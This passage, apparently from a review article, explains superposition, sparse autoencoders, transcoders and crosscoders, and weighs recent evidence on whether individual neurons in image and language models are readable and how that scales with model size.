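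With ε = 0.1, this formula guarantees about 22 trillion directions in the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. In 768 dimensions it guarantees only about seven, even though 768 perpendicular ones exist. Luisto gives a similar warning about the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a related theorem that interpretability papers often cite. These results show that a wide model has room for an enormous number of features, but not that it represents that many.

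### Three features in two dimensions

Overlapping directions interfere with each other, and how much this matters depends on how often several features are active together. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by storing three colours in two dimensions:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−½, √3/2)
- blue = (−½, −√3/2)

These directions are 120° apart, so each pair has a cosine of −½. The magnitude of that cosine, ½, equals the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions, so no other arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap.

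To store a mixture, we multiply each colour's direction by the amount of that colour and add the results. To read a colour back, we multiply the stored vector by that colour's direction, number by number, and add the products. We then replace any negative reading with zero, a rule called ReLU. The table shows the results for four mixtures.

| Colours present | Stored vector | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
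|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red 1, green 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red 1, green 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Red 1, green 1, blue 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A colour that appears alone is recovered perfectly. When two appear together, they are recovered at the wrong strength, and a weak one can disappear. When all three are at full strength, nothing is left, so white looks the same as black. If each colour is independently present in half of all inputs, two or more occur together half the time, but if each is present in only 1% of inputs, this happens in about one input in 3,400 and the errors hardly matter. The hypothesis therefore needs features to be sparse, meaning rarely active. Most features of language plausibly are, since few sentences mention DNA or Korean history.

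Some colours have the same stored vector, so no method of reading could tell them apart. For example, a dark red with a third of the full amount of red and no green or blue has the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of red, green and blue are ever present at once, each vector has only one possible source, although the simple method above still gets the strengths wrong.

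Ivanitskiy and colleagues also work out how many features can be active at once in larger spaces. They consider features that are either on or off, and add a small negative constant to each reading to cancel the interference. If the directions are as evenly spread as possible, this method correctly identifies every set of active features up to a size proportional to √d. If it only has to work for nearly all random sets, the limit rises to roughly d/log n, because interference from unrelated features tends to cancel out. For n = 8,000 features in d = 768 dimensions, √d is about 28 and d/log n is about 85, though the actual limits may differ from these values by constant factors.

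### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements without help. They gave small networks artificial inputs x, in which each feature was 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze these numbers into a shorter list h and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, Wᵀ maps the directions back to features, and b is a list of constants. The loss was the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

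One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

The same network without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. To see why, suppose the three colours are equally important features, and one at a time is active at full strength. In the triangle, each active feature causes readings of −½ for the other two, a squared error of ½, or 1.5 over the three cases. Dropping one feature and giving the other two perpendicular directions reduces the total to 1, because the error occurs only when the dropped feature is active. ReLU turns the readings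 of −½ into zeros, so the triangle's total error falls from 1.5 to zero.

Larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, also formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature had to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The numerator is the squared length of feature i's direction. The denominator adds up how much every feature, including i, overlaps with that direction (Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1). A feature with its own dimension scores 1, one of a pair pointing in opposite directions scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and one of three forming a triangle scores 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The features clustered at fractions like these rather than spreading evenly. In other experiments, features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones.

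Some of the toy networks could also compute with overlapping features, for instance by taking their absolute values. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger ones with a neuron for every feature. But they had chosen the toy networks' features and the sparsity of those features themselves, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

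### The neuron scores of 2023

Two studies in 2023 seemed to confirm that the neuron was the wrong unit. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. An annotator scored how well explanations fitted the neurons and their candidate replacements, described below, without knowing which was which. The annotator saw examples from each neuron's whole range of activation, because many neurons look simple when judged only by the examples that activate them most strongly. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. The maximum score was 14, according to Cammarata.

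At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work of explaining neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read examples of text along with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. They published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Cammarata, who started the project, gives the share of interpretable neurons as about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure.

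*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the explanations for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained, and found that even these were far from faithful.

Both figures depend partly on how good the explainer is. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores rose with more capable explainers. A neuron could also represent a single concept for which people have no word. Cammarata now attributes most of the apparent disorder to weak tools and flawed architectures.

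A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model whose only neuron is either on or off. The model faces four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only in A, the model predicts the token after A correctly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features overlap.

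Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons were active at a time, but they still got polysemantic neurons. They then left the model unchanged and trained a second one to decompose its activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few dictionary entries, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first uses an encoder to decide how much of each entry to include:

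f_i = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

Here x is the activation vector and b_d is a fixed starting point for all activations. Each row of W_e measures how well x matches one entry. The constants b_e are thresholds, usually negative, which keep slight matches from counting. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is a direction of length 1. Researchers usually call the entries "features", which assumes that they match features the network really uses. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

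‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Penalising the number of active entries would be more direct, but that number stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow. The directions must have length 1 because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

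For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three entries, which point in the same directions as red, green and blue above. The starting point is zero, λ is 0.4, and the activation is (2, 0.1). The table compares three ways to describe this activation.

| Strengths of red, green, blue | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.06, 0.12, 0 | (2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
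| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The exact description needs two entries and has the worst total. The best description uses red alone and leaves out the small second number as noise. An encoder with the same three directions and thresholds of −0.2 produces this description, because the match with red is 2, the matches with green and blue are negative, and 2 − 0.2 = 1.8.

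The penalty has also pushed the strength of red below its natural value of 2. This effect, called shrinkage, led researchers to develop several alternative designs, which Barez and colleagues describe. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each entry and leave any strength above it unchanged.

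### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model and studied a dictionary of 4,096 entries in most detail. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and 292 were active less than once in a million. The rest were much easier to explain than neurons. The median score on the annotator's scale was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons, though this slow process covered only 162 entries and neurons.

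One entry responded to DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. All ten randomly chosen examples with high activations were DNA, and the entry made the model more likely to write tokens such as "AGT". No neuron was equivalent to it, and the one with the most similar activity responded to DNA in only a tiny fraction of cases. An SAE for a second, separately trained model had an entry whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.92. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's parameters and trained another dictionary. Many of its entries responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

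In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether SAEs would work on a large model by applying them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot model. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, and a token activated fewer than 300 entries in each on average. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude said that it was the bridge. So the method could find recognisable concepts that affect a large model's behaviour. But about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active, so much of the extra capacity was wasted.

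OpenAI soon also trained Top-k SAEs on GPT-4, and researchers published ready-made dictionaries for open models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The models' large number of parameters had not prevented anyone from training a dictionary for one layer.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the network computed it. If an entry for "spider" is active before an MLP and an entry for "eight" is active after it, the SAEs do not show whether the first caused the second. A transcoder fills this gap by imitating the MLP. It reads the MLP's input, activates a few entries, and uses them to predict the output:

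output ≈ W_out z + b_out, where z = ReLU(W_in × input + b_in)

This has the same form as an MLP but many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. A researcher can follow a computation from what activates a unit to what that unit adds to the residual stream.

Separate dictionaries for each layer also duplicate features. A feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers will appear in ten dictionaries, and someone has to work out that the ten entries are the same. A crosscoder solves this by reading several layers at once and reconstructing them all from a single set of strengths. It can also read two models, such as a model before and after extra training. Entries that only one of the models uses then suggest what the training changed.

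| Method | What it reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one place | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP | That MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | The MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |
| Crosscoder | Several layers, or several models | All of them |

The cross-layer transcoder is the most expensive. Barez and colleagues give its number of parameters as

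(e d² / 2)(L² + 3L)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream, and e is the number of dictionary entries per dimension at each layer. A model with 7 billion parameters may have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With e = 32, its cross-layer transcoder would have about 300 billion parameters, over forty times as many as the model. An SAE of the same width at one layer would have only about 1 billion. Size therefore matters much more for describing a whole model this way than for describing a single layer.

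When researchers replaced every MLP's output in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder's imperfect reconstruction, the model's top prediction stayed the same for only about half of the prompts.

### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

A dictionary's entries depend partly on choices that have nothing to do with the network, such as the dictionary's size. As a dictionary grows, an entry may split into several narrower ones (feature splitting). An entry for "bank" might usefully split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, or it might split into several that only detect the word. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three entries for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, and one of them responded to single digits within it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries for the same 512 neurons, and the method doesn't determine which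 size is right.

Feature absorption is more serious for anyone who wants to use an entry as a detector. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an entry responds to words that start with S but not to "short", because a separate entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction.

The training objective favors this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and whatever else is distinctive about "short" as (0, 1), so that its activation on "short" is (1, 1). Two separate entries would each need a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing along the diagonal reconstructs the activation just as exactly with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The dictionary with the lower penalty has a general entry that looks right on most words but fails on particular ones. An entry for deception with the same kind of gap could miss the cases that matter.

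The dictionary also depends on the SAE's random starting values. Two SAEs of the same kind, trained on the same data with different random seeds, often share fewer than half of their entries. Common and clear entries, perhaps including the DNA entry, tend to recur, while rare ones vary considerably. Broader groups of related entries are more stable. A single dictionary is therefore not enough evidence to claim that a model "has" a certain feature.

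There may be no unique answer. One activation can have several sparse descriptions when the directions overlap a lot, just as dark red and salmon had the same stored vector. Mathematicians have proved that dictionary learning can recover the original directions under certain conditions, including low overlap, but Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

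### Google DeepMind's negative results

SAEs might still be useful even if their entries are somewhat arbitrary. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. If dictionary entries match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from them should work well on unfamiliar prompts, because it is less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

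Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it had not trained on. Probes that used SAE entries did distinctly worse on those prompts. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team concluded that SAEs would not transform the field soon and lowered the priority of further work on them.

Researchers had spent years improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, the usual measure of a dictionary's quality. Barez and colleagues report that these gains do not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks.

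Defenders replied that the test suited probes better than SAEs. A probe needs a concept that people can label in advance, such as harmful intent, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can reveal things nobody was looking for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this case. The defence is reasonable, but it sets a lower goal than the original one, which was to find the units that networks compute with. A method can suggest interesting hypotheses without finding those units.

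### Dictionaries in 2026

Researchers now largely use SAEs to explore what a model might represent, and probes or other supervised methods when they already know the concept, as Barez and colleagues recommend. Barez and colleagues also suggest transcoders for studying MLPs and crosscoders for comparing models. Small dictionaries can also be useful for monitoring models in operation, because they take little compute to run. Google DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, later in 2025.

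Researchers now also need more evidence to support a claim about a dictionary entry. Barez and colleagues want them to check whether removing the entry removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. They also ask researchers to report the share of inactive entries and the dictionary's stability across seeds. They advise treating a dictionary as one valid approximation among several, not as a list of the model's true features.

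Some groups have started changing the model to fit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which researchers train a language model further together with its SAE, while forcing the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular. Each activation then has only one possible description. The model largely keeps its performance, but the dictionary describes the retrained model and may not apply to the original.

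## Whether single neurons are readable, and whether size makes them less so

Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues in a long essay published in October 2026 that most neurons are readable. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons without training a second model and worrying about how closely it resembles the original.

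### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with about 10,000 neurons, was a standard test case for early interpretability researchers. They could read its first layers fairly well but not its last ones. Researchers at the time thought people could make sense of only about 5% of the neurons in the last layer, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of an essay by Nick Cammarata. The most famous puzzle was neuron 4e:55, which responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

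The main tool for studying such neurons was feature visualization. It starts from random pixels, calculates how each one affects the neuron's activation, and repeatedly adjusts them to increase that activation. The resulting artificial image activates the neuron very strongly, but parts of it may have little to do with what the neuron detects. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of cats and dogs, and the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur. A viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the neuron detected animals.

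Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure so that the artificial images activated the network along the same routes as real photographs. They also looked for images that suppressed the neuron as strongly as possible. The images that activated it most strongly reportedly all contained a V shape, such as a fox's face, a jet of flame, the spray from a fireboat or the nose of a car. The images that suppressed it most showed round things, including balls, wheels and round faces. On this reading, the neuron measures how pointed a shape is, and it responds to cats and cars because both can be pointed.

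"Pointed" is a broad description, and someone determined to find a property that cats and cars share will probably find one. But "pointed" predicts things that "cats and cars" does not. A fox should activate the neuron more than a round-faced cat does, and a wheel should suppress it even though wheels are parts of cars.

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, gave a second famous example, a car feature that spread into a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores the car feature among the dog neurons and later layers recover it. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Olah in 2019, now writes that nothing in the later layers uses that combination. According to 高, his team traced the circuit again, cutting connections to see what changed, and found that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on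 both sides. Both cars and dogs can fit this description, and the signal then continues into separate circuits for each. Cammarata says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published case.

Superposition could still occur elsewhere, and neurons could be unreadable without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways this can happen, including features that are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, a network with two neurons might store two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). There is no superposition because it has no more features than neurons, but each feature affects both neurons, so neither can be interpreted alone. Showing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 therefore doesn't show that its neurons are readable.

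*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's view that old architectures were part of the problem.

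### The same network at many sizes

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer techniques that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer, but found that 99–100% were easy to interpret in the retrained model's. 高 gives a similar figure, over 99%, for the last layer of ConvNeXt, a more recent image model.

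Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range in size. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should be the hardest to read. He found all of them broadly readable. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, so one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular kinds. But he saw no size at which the network began to mix concepts arbitrarily.

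高 also describes an extreme case in which he cut one early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream, so information could not travel around it. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One detected curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to round shapes.

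The squeezed layer is a weaker test of superposition than it looks, because curves appear in nearly every photograph. In the toy models of 2022, networks packed in extra features only when each was rarely active, so the theory of superposition might also predict ten broad, tidy neurons here. The 300-fold comparison is better evidence, because the last layers detect much rarer things, such as particular kinds of car. But even a large image model of this type is tiny compared with Kimi K3, which has roughly 250 million neurons.

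### How a neuron comes to respond to broccoli

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. In an example 高 recounts, a neuron that first detects yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, to round things, to animals that stand in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the neuron made no sense. Cammarata gives a real example from a language model, in which a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

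A chain of associations can connect almost any two things after the fact, so finding one is weak evidence. The order in which a neuron picks up its triggers is a better test. If Cammarata is right, this neuron should respond to "iy" first, then to "diy", and only later to the full phrase. Superposition gives no reason to expect that order, since it allows a network to combine any two things that rarely occur together. Cammarata had not watched neurons develop when he first described the pattern in 2021, but he has now, and he writes that it holds "everywhere I've seen". When he retrained InceptionV1's original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, but even the least legible neurons he could find were gaining triggers related to those they already had.

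Even if a neuron that fires for both flowers and broccoli developed that way for a sensible reason, researchers can't tell from that neuron alone which one is in the picture. They would have to look at other neurons as well.

### An audit of Qwen3-32B

In many current language models, a neuron can be strongly active in either a positive or a negative direction. The design, called SwiGLU, multiplies two numbers to get each activation:

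a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and g and u are two lists of learned weights. The first factor, SiLU(g·x), acts as a gate. If g·x is 3, the gate is open, with a value of 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 when u·x is 2, and −5.7 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −3, the first factor is only −0.14, so the same two values of u·x produce activations of −0.3 and 0.3. The neuron's positive and negative activations are its two poles, and they can serve different functions.

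In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3. If the percentages were the same in Kimi K3, 10 to 20 million of its 500 million poles would not yet be understood. At a constant percentage, a larger model has more unexplained neurons even if each neuron is just as easy to read.

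Cammarata's most important warning about these numbers concerns weak activations. His "Trump neuron" responds most strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The weaker the activations an auditor examines, the more things each neuron seems to respond to, although Cammarata says most of the additional things are related to the main one.

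The results also depend on how an auditor decides which activations are strong. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and its activation exceeds 1 on 1% of tokens. An auditor who examines the top 1% of tokens will include everything above 1, while one who examines activations over half the maximum will include only those above 5. The two could reasonably disagree about whether the neuron has one function or three. Cammarata is somewhat against using a single rule for all neurons.

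Some errors make neurons look less readable than they are. The auditing tool used only the text before each activation, so it did not detect that many of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata examined small samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He does not think a single score matters much, but included one because early readers felt lost without it.

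These percentages need a control like Heap and colleagues', because a description as broad as "one job with related offshoots" might also fit neurons in a network that has learned nothing. Running the same audit on a randomised copy of Qwen3-32B would show how many of the copy's poles an auditor would still call readable.

Weak activations could also matter more than Cammarata's audit implies. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several language models and found that even the neurons most closely tied to one concept responded to others. Each concept tended to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap. For example, a neuron's activations might be near 8 for one concept and near 3 for another. An auditor who looked only at the strongest activations would notice only the first concept, but the rest of the network might be using both.

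### Removing the weakest activations

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire and including Cammarata, tested whether a model uses its weak activations by removing them. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. They made a new selection for every token, so a neuron set to zero for one token could be kept for the next. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

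The baseline is the same model with nothing removed. If its loss was 2.0, a 2.9% rise would bring it to 2.058. The model would then typically give the correct next token about 94% of the probability it gave before, a small drop considering how much activity was removed.

A small average increase in loss can hide serious damage on a few tokens. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the correct answer less than 1/300 of its former probability. Tigges and colleagues describe the effects on the model's capabilities as modest.

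They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's focus on strong activations, at least for this model. But the experiment shows only that few neurons matter at a time, not that those neurons are easy to understand.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped cases with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers classify neurons by function because people can disagree about whether two topics are the same concept. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

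### Descriptions that predict when a neuron fires

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuronScope* that automated single-pass methods struggle to describe neurons that respond to several concepts. Tigges and colleagues instead had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. They then tested what another model, the judge, could do with the descriptions.

In one test, the judge used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. Guessing would score 50% if half the passages were of each kind, so the descriptions contain information about the neurons.

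However, random text makes this test fairly easy. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so a judge could do well even with the vaguer description "places in the western United States". Testing on passages about Utah or Wyoming would show whether the neuron responds to Colorado in particular.

An accuracy of 95% could also be far too low for finding a rare event. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the neuron fires in 100, and the judge correctly flags 95 of them. But the judge also wrongly flags 4,995 others, so fewer than one in 50 of the passages it flags are correct.

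Simulation is a harder test because the judge has to predict how active the neuron is on each token. The researchers switched off the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its real activations with the simulated ones. Where the neuron was highly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired. For example, if switching off the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, the simulated activations would undo about 0.006. A short description therefore captures much of what the neuron contributes when it is strongly active, but the score leaves out weaker activations.

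The judge also wrote new texts from the descriptions, and these activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test because a collection that large had many chances to contain a near-perfect trigger. The result shows that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons. The descriptions could still be incomplete, because text written to activate a neuron as strongly as possible will not reveal its other uses. InceptionV1's artificial images misled researchers in a similar way.

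### What a neuron writes

A neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron "a context-gated steering vector". A neuron could fire on many unrelated inputs and still add a multiple of w each time.

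*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, used the J-lens to read these output vectors as words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, so this is not a clear case of polysemanticity, even though the topics are unrelated. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

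Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that is right, researchers don't need a separate dictionary for each layer to interpret them.

How reassuring this is depends on what someone wants to know. The neuron's only effect on the output is to make "John" more likely. But it is useless on its own for monitoring the model for hacking, because it is equally active for Bible study. A complete description has to cover both the inputs that activate a neuron and its effect on the output.

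The figure of 1% also relies on the J-lens, which could miss a second concept that no single token expresses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the text positions the J-lens averages over are very noisy, and that a version that mostly discards them more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Repeating the neuron study with this version would be a useful check on the figure.

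Another approach reads neurons from their weights without running the model at all. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, convert a neuron's weights into a score for every token in the vocabulary and measure the kurtosis of the scores:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If one token in 1,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is nearly 1,000. Neurons that represent a single coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis, because a few related tokens stand out from the rest. The method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that raise the kurtosis, to separate the concepts they contain. Its premise is that many neurons' weights still need to be separated into concepts, so it is a compromise between reading neurons as they are and replacing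 them with a learned dictionary.

Facts are harder to read from single neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers consider the fact readable even though it is spread across neurons. But to read it, a person would have to find and read the whole group.

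### Twenty-three models

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model, so it cannot show what happens as models grow. In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons per token each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

Google's Gemma 3 family covers the widest range. The totals in the second row of the table are the number of neurons needed divided by the share needed.

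| | Smallest Gemma 3 | Largest Gemma 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 270 million | 27 billion | × 100 |
| MLP neurons | about 37,000 | about 1.33 million | × 36 |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | × 0.57 |
| Neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 | × 20 |

The largest model uses a smaller share of its neurons on each token than the smallest, but it has so many more neurons that it needs about 20 times as many. Reading descriptions of the neurons behind a single token, at one per second, would take about four hours for the smallest model and more than three days without a break for the largest.

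The other families show the same pattern less strongly.

| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | × 100 | 14,000 to 286,000 | × 20.5 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | × 23 | 31,000 to 187,000 | × 6.1 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | × 7 | 45,000 to 105,000 | × 2.3 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | × 4 | 121,000 to 170,000 | × 1.4 |

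In all four families, the number of neurons needed grows with model size, but more slowly than the number of parameters. Other factors also matter, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

These numbers bear on the sceptical view, which Potts disputes, that explanations of large systems are bound to be uselessly complex. An account of everything behind one prediction does get longer in the larger of these models. An account of 286,000 neurons is already too long for anyone to hold in mind, so size is an obstacle for a person who wants to read all of it. Size is less of an obstacle for someone with a narrower question, or for software that can search the descriptions.

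The test measures only how many neurons a model uses at once, not whether individual neurons are harder to read in larger models. A neuron for Colorado may be just as readable among a million others as among 37,000. The title *LLMs are not already clean* therefore goes further than the data. inneratom-ai promises a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

The comparison may also slightly overstate how many more neurons large models need. Large models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase is a stricter limit in absolute terms. It allows a loss of 3 to rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2 to rise by only 0.058. Keeping the most strongly activated neurons is also a crude selection method, since a strong activation may have little effect on a particular answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, select neurons by their estimated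 effect instead, and find that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE entries do.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for most predictions. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis found that larger models have more neurons that never activate and more that detect particular tokens. Both kinds are inactive on most text, so a model can do without them for most predictions.

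### The expert that Goodfire left out

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% understates how many neurons its own model uses. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token. Goodfire left it untouched, so all of its neurons stayed on, but did not count them. Counting them raises the share of active neurons that the model kept to about 18%. This matches a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, because (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%.

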